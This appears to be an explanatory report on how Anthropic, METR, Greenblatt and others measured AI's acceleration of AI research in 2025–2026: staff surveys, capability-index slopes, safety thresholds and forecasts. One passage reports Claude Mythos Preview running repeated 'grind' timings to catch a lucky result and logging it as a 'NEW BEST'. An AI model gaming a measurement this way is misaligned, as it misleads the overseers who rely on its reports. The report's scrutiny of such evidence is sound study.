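METR considers surveys a flawed but useful addition to other evidence. They are cheap and can address topics that would otherwise be nearly impossible to study, but people have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities.

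### The survey of August 2025

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they used Claude in 59% of their work and thought it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that a year earlier the figures were 28% and 20%. These averages are only approximate, because respondents to the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, chose from ranges such as 20–40% instead of giving a number.

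For most kinds of task, staff reported that with Claude they spent slightly less time and produced considerably more. They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, such as building extra charts or tidying up old code. If Claude was involved in 59% of their work, about 16% of all their work was new. Suppose someone's output rose from 100 units to 150. If 16% of that was new work, they produced 126 units of the work they would have done anyway, a gain of 26% instead of 50%. The other 24 units had some value, but probably less, since nobody had thought them worth doing before.

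More than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to Claude. Some may have counted only work they didn't need to check at all. Even so, the answers show that AI can help with most of a person's work without being able to replace them.

Anthropic compared the 50% figure with its own records, in which engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day after the company adopted Claude Code, its coding agent. This is weak support, because Demirer and colleagues found that pull requests can rise much faster than finished software. Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to respond, since about half of the respondents answered a general invitation and the rest answered direct messages, to which 31% of recipients replied. The answers weren't anonymous, so some people may have overstated how much their employer's product helped them.

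### Sixteen people and a safety threshold

The next survey was much smaller, but more depended on it because Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals and explain how it had reduced them.

In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 had a better than even chance of becoming able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its harness and tools. Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

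Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that each of the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

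The staff's comments are more informative than the vote because they describe specific weaknesses that forecasters can check for in later models. Several thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job, and it sometimes finished an entry-level researcher's week-long task in less than a day with some help. But it lacked "taste", struggled to change its plans in response to new information, and lost track of what was going on in large codebases.

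The 16 also estimated how much Opus 4.6 increased their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (twice as productive) and a mean of 152%. If all 16 answered, the mean without the highest estimate would be about 115%. Anthropic noted that earlier surveys, which focused on the heaviest users, had produced higher estimates.

### METR's objections

Anthropic used the same survey in its February 2026 risk report as the main evidence that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about this risk.

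One of METR's main objections is that the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", did not distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have looked unanimously reassuring.

METR also doubts that staff can judge such things accurately, since the developers in its own trial felt faster with AI while working more slowly. It especially doubts that people who have used a model only briefly can judge the most it could do with better tools.

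METR considers some other problems less serious. The survey's title mentioned the safety level at stake, and its first lines told staff that Anthropic would use their answers to rule that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. This wording may have encouraged low estimates.

The sample was also small. If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff believed that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

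The follow-up conversations could also have biased the result. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it received only summaries of the conversations. But even without pressure, following up only with people who gave one kind of answer corrects mistakes in only one direction. Nobody checked whether any of the 11 who answered "unlikely" had imagined a harder threshold than the real one.

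One of the five also never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". In fact, 15 people thought the chance was below 50% and one didn't say.

METR also objects that a model doesn't have to replace researchers to be dangerous, and this objection would apply even to a perfect survey. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the overall direction, progress could still become much faster.

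METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the public having used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but let METR publish it in full.

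METR could draw on public experience with Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had released it. When only a company's own staff and a few partners have used a model, there is much less outside evidence to make up for a weak survey.

### Four times as productive

Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Claude Mythos Preview, which it at first gave only to selected partners. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so within three months. Anthropic didn't follow up with the respondents this time, but it suspected that doing so would have lowered these numbers.

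It later published a longer version of the survey. According to Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, most staff didn't expect Mythos Preview to be a full replacement. They thought it would probably manage clearly scoped week-long tasks, and gave it almost even odds on ambiguous ones.

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about 4x. Anthropic wrote that it took this result seriously and that the result matched its own experience of the model.

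Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, seems to describe the same survey and gives more detail. Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude most of the extra work AI makes possible. But Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases.

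One likely bias is that people think first of the tasks a new model speeds up most and overlook the remaining bottlenecks, which makes their estimates too high.

Anthropic found a similar pattern when staff credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions in its first weeks. The company checked each claim and found the contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified, and staff had mistaken this for an independent discovery.

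Anthropic also published examples of the model's mistakes. In one, Mythos Preview had finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most with names like "grind" and "finalgrind". It was timing the same code repeatedly to get a lucky measurement, and it recorded one such result as a "NEW BEST". Counting experiments would have overstated its productivity.

### What the number could mean

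The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt complained in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the fourfold figure meant. He distinguished four measures that people might call uplift, which can give very different numbers.

Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours a week on programming and 20 hours on everything else, both before and after adopting AI. With AI, they now produce code each week that would take 140 hours to write by hand. They would have considered about 40 hours' worth of that code worth writing by hand, and the rest has almost no value.

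| Measure | What it asks | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Current work acceleration | How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? | 4 times |
| Serial labor acceleration | How much faster would staff have to work without AI to be equally productive? | 1.5 times |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times as many staff would the company need without AI to be equally productive? | At least 1.5 times |
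| Share of work done by AI | How much of the code did AI write, for instance? | Nearly all |

The first figure is 4 because last week's work would have taken 20 + 140 = 160 hours instead of 40. But the valuable part would have taken only 20 + 40 = 60 hours, so an engineer who worked 1.5 times as fast could have done it in a 40-hour week. The parallel figure is usually higher than the serial one because adding people helps less than speeding up the same people. For example, extra people have to coordinate, and some steps must wait for others.

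Greenblatt regards serial labor acceleration as one of the most relevant measures of how close AI is to automating AI research. It covers everything staff do, including meetings and thinking. In April 2026, Greenblatt's low-confidence best guess was that Mythos Preview accelerated serial labor at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.55 overall and 1.75 for research engineering alone. Greenblatt thought well-informed Anthropic employees also believed the true factor was closer to 1.5 than to 4.

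### From faster staff to faster progress

Even a true fourfold acceleration of labor wouldn't make AI progress four times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Greenblatt estimates the pace of research as

research pace = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is the serial labor acceleration and *C* is the factor by which computing power for experiments has grown. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. If only labor changes, *C* stays at 1, and a labor factor of 4 makes research 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast.

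Research in this sense means finding better methods. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to this and one third to larger training runs, which don't speed up just because staff do. The overall pace is therefore

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

times what it would be without AI. This describes the pace at one moment and leaves out the possibility that new ideas become harder to find.

The result depends heavily on the labor exponent, which nobody knows. Greenblatt considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. Redoing the sum with these values gives:

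| Labor exponent | Overall pace if labor is 4 times as fast | Overall pace if labor is 1.55 times as fast | Labor factor needed to double the overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.75 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 3.7 |

This matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of "dramatic acceleration" if automating AI research causes it. A true fourfold acceleration of labor would reach that threshold with an exponent of 0.7 but fall far short with 0.3. At Greenblatt's own estimate of 1.55, the exponent makes little difference, because the pace rises by only about 10% to 25%. A better estimate of labor acceleration could therefore show whether the disagreement over the exponent matters in practice yet.

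Anthropic also concluded that Mythos Preview less than doubled the pace of progress, but said that doubling it would take roughly ten times the fourfold uplift it had observed, or a factor of about 40. Greenblatt is very skeptical of the second claim if uplift means something like serial labor acceleration. Under Greenblatt's formula, a factor of 40 would double the pace only if the exponent were about 0.25, below the low end of the plausible range. This check is rough because Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30 times. Anthropic could still be right if its fourfold figure exaggerates labor acceleration and would continue to do so as models improve.

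Greenblatt would have changed their forecasts a great deal if the fourfold figure had been true in the serial sense:

| Milestone | Greenblatt's median in April 2026 | If labor were really 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| "Automated Coder", roughly AI that can take over an AI company's programming | 4 years away | 1.3 years away |
| AI that matches people at AI research and development | 5 years away | 2.5 years away |

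Most of this change would come from learning that the models had less far to go, since a true factor of 4 would mean they were already much more capable than Greenblatt had thought. Faster progress would account for a smaller part. Similarly, some people at Anthropic might push their forecasts back if they learned that the true factor was 1.5.

### Records of what Claude did

Companies can avoid some of the problems with self-reports by looking at records of the work itself. Anthropic published several kinds of these records in *When AI builds itself*. They show that Claude was already better than skilled people at some clearly specified tasks and improving quickly at open-ended ones.

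The best example of a clearly specified task is a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so companies can't expect to train their real models 52 times faster. But the comparison between models is fair because the task stayed the same.

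Claude also did well on the problem of getting a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one, where results can be clearly scored. Two researchers worked on it for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

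Anthropic used records of staff's coding sessions to measure how often Claude succeeded at open-ended work. In the hardest group of tasks, where the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one case, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to find the single obscure setting that caused the crashes. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

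These success rates are also imperfect, because another copy of Claude graded the sessions and could count one as a success if the user never noticed a mistake. Staff also choose what to ask for, so the tasks may change from month to month. The 50-point rise is probably too large for these problems to fully explain, but the 76% is hard to compare with any human figure.

Research also requires deciding what to try next. Anthropic tested Claude models on this using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Each model received the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which was given the session's outcome, compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's proposal better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

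Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so this doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgment than they did. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is good evidence of progress, but neither set of moments shows how Claude compares with people on an ordinary day.

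In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. This is the most dramatic of Anthropic's figures, but probably the least useful. Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that reviewing code has become a new bottleneck. When Anthropic later tested Claude Mythos 5, it still judged the model well below its human engineers at automated AI research.

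### Making staff reports more useful

Lab staff know things that tests and logs don't record, such as whether they trust a model with a week of work and what goes wrong when they do. They also notice weaknesses that nobody has thought to test. Their reports are therefore useful for identifying what a new model can't do yet, but much less reliable as a measure of how much it speeds up the company.

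Anthropic asked different groups of people different questions in its three surveys, so the apparent rise in productivity gains, from 1.5 times in August 2025 to 2 times in February 2026 and 4 times in March, may partly reflect those differences. Anthropic could learn more by asking the same people the same question about each new model. If they always exaggerate by the same factor, the ratio between two of their answers is still correct.

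Some improvements would take almost no effort. METR recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, and letting people give any percentage or at least choose an answer such as "<1% chance". It also wants companies to report how long respondents had used the model. A company that follows up on answers could choose respondents at random, which would reveal mistakes in both directions.

Deciding whom to ask is harder. Anthropic points out that heavy users know a model best but may have work that is unusually easy to automate. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who fully understand the different definitions of uplift than from a representative sample. A broad sample can describe how people's own work has changed, but estimating how much the whole company has sped up takes someone who understands the definitions and can see the bottlenecks. A company could survey both groups and publish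 the results separately.

Greenblatt also wants companies to publish the exact questions, and senior staff to state their own estimates using a precise definition. Ideally, an outside organization would run the same survey at every company, which would make the results comparable and help reduce bias in employees' answers. Employees might overestimate their productivity because they are enthusiastic about their company's product, or understate the model's abilities to avoid burdensome safety requirements.

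Surveys would also be more convincing alongside evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. METR suggests tracking the fall in computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, and how much companies spend on each part of their research. If staff really had become four times as productive, these measures should eventually show faster progress, although it might be hard to tell how much of the change was due to AI.

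## How AI companies weigh the evidence together

After testing a new model, an AI company has benchmark scores, records of the code the model wrote, and the opinions of staff who used it. These often support different conclusions. In October 2026, for example, staff at Anthropic thought its best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

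The company still has to judge how dangerous the model is. Anthropic, whose reasoning outsiders have examined closely, asks whether the model can substitute for the company's own researchers and whether AI has doubled the company's pace of progress. Both questions are narrower than asking whether the model is "human-level", which wouldn't help much because the phrase is so hard to define.

### Substitution and doubling

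The substitution question is about what a model can do. In a February 2026 survey, Anthropic asked 16 staff a version of it about replacing an entry-level researcher.

The doubling question is about the effect AI has already had. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the two conditions in the version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026:

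- Anthropic observes or expects its overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The cause is plausibly that AI has automated research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

A company can reach either threshold without the other. For example, the pace of progress might double while people still choose the direction of research. Or a model might be able to do an entry-level researcher's whole job without doubling the pace, because experiments would have to wait for computing power.

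Both questions are easier to answer than "is it human-level?" because they specify the people (Anthropic's researchers), the tasks (the ones they do at work) and the conditions. But the answers are much narrower, since a model that could do all of Anthropic's research might still be unable to manage a bathroom renovation.

### Comparing two slopes

Anthropic measures how fast its models are improving with its own version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR calls this version the AECI. The company plots each model's score against time, divides the history into an earlier and a later period, and fits a line to each. If the later line is twice as steep, the models are improving twice as fast.

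Anthropic first made this comparison for Claude Mythos Preview, and the result depended on where it split the trend into earlier and later periods. Suppose, for example, that the index starts at 100 and reaches 112 after 12 months, 118 after 18 months and 130 after 24 months. If the split is at 12 months, the index rises by 1 point a month before it and 1.5 points a month after it, so progress becomes 1.5 times as fast. If the same scores are split at 18 months, the rate goes from 1 point a month to 2, so progress becomes twice as fast.

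It is also hard to tell a lasting change of pace from a single jump when there is data for only a short period after an apparent speedup. For instance, a company might train one unusually large model that scores well above the trend, then go back to improving at the old rate. A line fitted to the first few months would be steep in both cases, so only later models can show whether the faster pace has continued.

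This delays any warning from the comparison. Suppose the normal rate is one point a month and each score could be off by two points. Two months after the pace doubles, the newest model is only two points above the old trend, which could be an error. After a year, it is 12 points above. Anthropic's policy partly allows for this delay, because it is enough for the company to *expect* a doubling.

### What Anthropic reported from August to November

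In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering the previous six months. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. However, it was less confident than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

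In the published report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but below a factor of 2. Anthropic also wrote a private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

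The two versions don't contradict each other, since Anthropic's best guess was below 2. But readers of the public version couldn't tell whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.9. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements.

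In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 was far from able to substitute for its researchers, and saw no sustained doubling caused by AI. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that the card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models gave about 1.7. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

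### METR's investigation

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. It didn't request or receive access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

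Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Each compares the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the earlier rate:

| Estimate | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across alternative ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
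| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models made almost two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year.

The confidence interval makes this result look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the wider range comes mainly from different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. For example, a rise from 80% to 90% on a benchmark could be a small step or a huge one, depending on how hard the last questions are. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the scores can't show which is right. The problem gets worse as more of Anthropic's benchmarks saturate.

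METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress. If the first explanation is right, the true figure is probably well below 2.

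The factor of 1.9 also depends on the choice of baseline. Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025. If its normal pace was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the factor would fall to about 1.6.

Unreleased models provided some of the strongest evidence that the change will last. The newer internal models make it much harder to believe that there was a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at the public models could make that argument. METR could include models that Anthropic never released because it dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it.

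### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed a good deal in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

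METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". So by October, Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, probably mainly because of AI, but its models still couldn't replace its researchers. A company that asked only whether AI could replace its researchers would have missed this speedup.

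Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for a future model, but couldn't describe them publicly because Anthropic thought the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

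Publishing everything might not have settled the matter either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very unsure about it too.

Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, and several details affect how far they should. METR took no payment from Anthropic but did use Anthropic's models for free. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One METR team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also admits that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticizes redactions.

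### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

On the same day, METR published a second document about Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thinks these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra goes further and concludes that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

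The three positions (plausibly crossed by July, crossed by November, and about to be crossed) are close together, and part of the difference comes from the wording of the policy. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR's baseline is the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had improved faster than this average for some earlier period, the current pace would be less than twice the policy's baseline. But AI was already helping a little by 2025. Without that help, METR's baseline would have been lower, and the current pace would look even faster by comparison.

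It is also unclear how much of the doubling AI has to cause. If AI accounts for 80% of METR's estimated 90% increase, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic therefore hasn't reached the threshold if AI must cause the whole doubling, but it has, or nearly has, if AI only has to be the main cause.

Finally, the policy refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, the kind AI does best. METR found in its tests that progress is much harder to measure on tasks requiring judgment.

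The evidence therefore makes it plausible that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but doesn't prove it. If Anthropic hasn't crossed it yet, it may soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The policy also counts expected acceleration, so a company that predicts it will cross the threshold within months has arguably crossed it already.

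### What a doubled pace implies about staff

Cotra shows that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more.

As in Greenblatt's calculation, AI speeds up the search for better methods but not the growth of training runs. If better methods normally account for a share *s* of progress, then making overall progress *k* times as fast requires methods to improve

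1 + (*k* − 1)/*s*

times as fast. To double the overall pace, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast if *s* is two thirds, or three times as fast if *s* is one half.

If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, and only labor speeds up, labor has to increase by the square of the improvement, or about 6 to 9 times. Cotra uses a wider range of 4 to 9 times because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

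Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labor. This raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 times, as if every Anthropic researcher experienced ten days for each day that passed outside, though it could be substantially higher or lower.

The factor of 12 that staff reported is surprisingly close to this. But it came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Greenblatt's formula for converting labor into pace implies that a true factor of 12 would nearly triple overall progress. Either the staff overestimated their speed or, as Cotra suspects, good ideas are becoming harder to find.

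The polls also cast doubt on Anthropic's claim from the spring that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40 times. By October, METR estimated that the pace had about doubled, while staff reported an uplift of only 12 times. Even if the polls were accurate, the estimate of 40 was probably far too high, and a company that relied on it would have expected much more warning than it got.

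### How forecasters changed their dates

Some people close to the companies expected rapid automation. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that AI could do AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028. Many independent forecasters were more cautious. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

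The largest published change came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They use the term for AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. Before the update, even the group's most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

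They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That capability is much closer to what most people mean by human-level AI, and the forecast is far earlier than those of the expert panel surveyed that spring.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to predict when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Predicted date |
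|---|---|
| The group's full model, using only the runs that match METR's result | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they aren't independent. Most of them rely on Anthropic data from roughly the same period. If AI's contribution was smaller than METR thinks, or the recent pace was temporary, several of the dates would be wrong in the same direction.

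The earliest date is also weak because it rests on a small and unusual set of simulated futures from a model that had just made a bad prediction. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given a chance of under 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures in which this happened, which is a standard way to use new evidence. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates became later. The group is still trying to work out where the model went wrong.

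The size of the revision also depends on where in METR's range the true value lies. If Anthropic's pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3, and AI had caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.24. Greenblatt had expected roughly that much, so forecasters would have little reason to move their dates. Those who moved them by a year or more are relying on METR's central estimate, and therefore on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

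Cotra goes further, arguing that if faster research produces better AI, which then speeds up research, simply extending the trend leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks much closer, but is less sure that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

For progress to speed up, each improvement in AI has to add more research effort than the extra effort the next one requires. Suppose a gain of one point on the index adds 10% to the company's effective research effort. The next point arrives sooner if it takes 5% more effort than the last, but later if it takes 15% more. In the second case, progress slows even though AI is doing more of the research.

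Davidson thinks METR's results show that better models add much more labor than expected. The results are weaker evidence about whether computing power will limit progress. A doubled pace of progress rules out the most extreme view, that extra labor barely helps without more chips. But a shortage of chips could still stop the acceleration once progress is several times today's speed. Davidson concludes that the evidence "could still go either way".

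### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's General Capability Index, which serves the same purpose as Anthropic's index, had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute.

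One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment, neither of which would count toward Anthropic's threshold.

The share of code changes that involve a person, 88%, is a useful measure of how close AI is to working without people (substitution), but a poor measure of how much it speeds them up (acceleration). Suppose all code changes take people equally long. If AI does 12% of them alone and doesn't help with the rest, programmers get through their work only about 1.14 times as fast. If AI also halves the human time on the other 88%, they work about 2.3 times as fast, even though the share of changes that involve a person is the same.

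On November 29, The News International published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, under the headline *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

This and the October report could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. DeepMind's index compares the current pace with the past, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about what AI contributes now. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. AI could be supplying that extra effort. The index would then rise as steadily as before, although it would have slowed without AI.

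The same problem affects Anthropic's figures. The doubling in slope is measured against an earlier period, not against how fast Anthropic would be moving today without AI. If progress would otherwise have slowed, AI's contribution is larger than the slopes suggest.

Something may also have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview, or Kavukcuoglu may have been optimistic. An interview is weaker evidence than the index because it contains no measurement that others could check. But an index can take months to reflect a change that the head of a lab would probably notice sooner.

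### OpenAI's milestones

OpenAI has described its progress mainly through milestones. It says it has achieved its goal of an automated research intern, and its other goals include a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Its November figures suggest that such an intern still needs a lot of help, because its agents completed fewer than half of the two- to four-hour research tasks on their own.

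OpenAI's safety thresholds also differ from Anthropic's. The Preparedness Framework it published in April 2025 sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

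Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, while OpenAI's higher threshold, "Critical", is a fivefold increase. By Cotra's simple method, the gap is even larger in terms of labor, since a doubling requires researchers to work about 6 to 9 times as fast and a fivefold increase requires about 50 to 80 times. A company that had clearly crossed Anthropic's threshold could still be far from OpenAI's. If one company announced that it had crossed its own threshold and the other announced that it hadn't, the first wouldn't necessarily have better AI.

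### When the evidence conflicts

Anthropic has changed which evidence it relies on as its models have improved. It moved from research tests to its staff survey for the substitution question, and the slope of the index has become the main public evidence for the doubling question. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, according to the company, but the company doesn't treat this as proof of faster progress.

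DeepMind also gives its index more weight than its output records. It found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its code. This fits the studies of ordinary software companies, where the amount of code rose far more than the number of finished products.

METR put more weight on evidence from inside the research process. It treated the Slack polls as a weak signal and used the index as the evidence it could publish, while the internal measures it found most informative stayed secret. This priority is reasonable because those measures may show a change before finished models do, but they are also the hardest evidence for anyone else to check.

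Anthropic and DeepMind disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. At both companies AI writes most of the code, and neither has said that its models can replace its researchers. The main difference is that Anthropic's index has started rising faster and DeepMind's hasn't. Perhaps Anthropic's models help more with research, or its researchers use them more. DeepMind's index may also include benchmarks on which progress has been slower. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, as METR suspects, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.

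Epoch AI's public index covers every company, but it can't fully settle this because it leaves out most unreleased models, which provided some of the best evidence at Anthropic. An outside group could answer much of the question by scoring both companies' internal models on the same benchmarks and dating each model from when most of the staff could use it.
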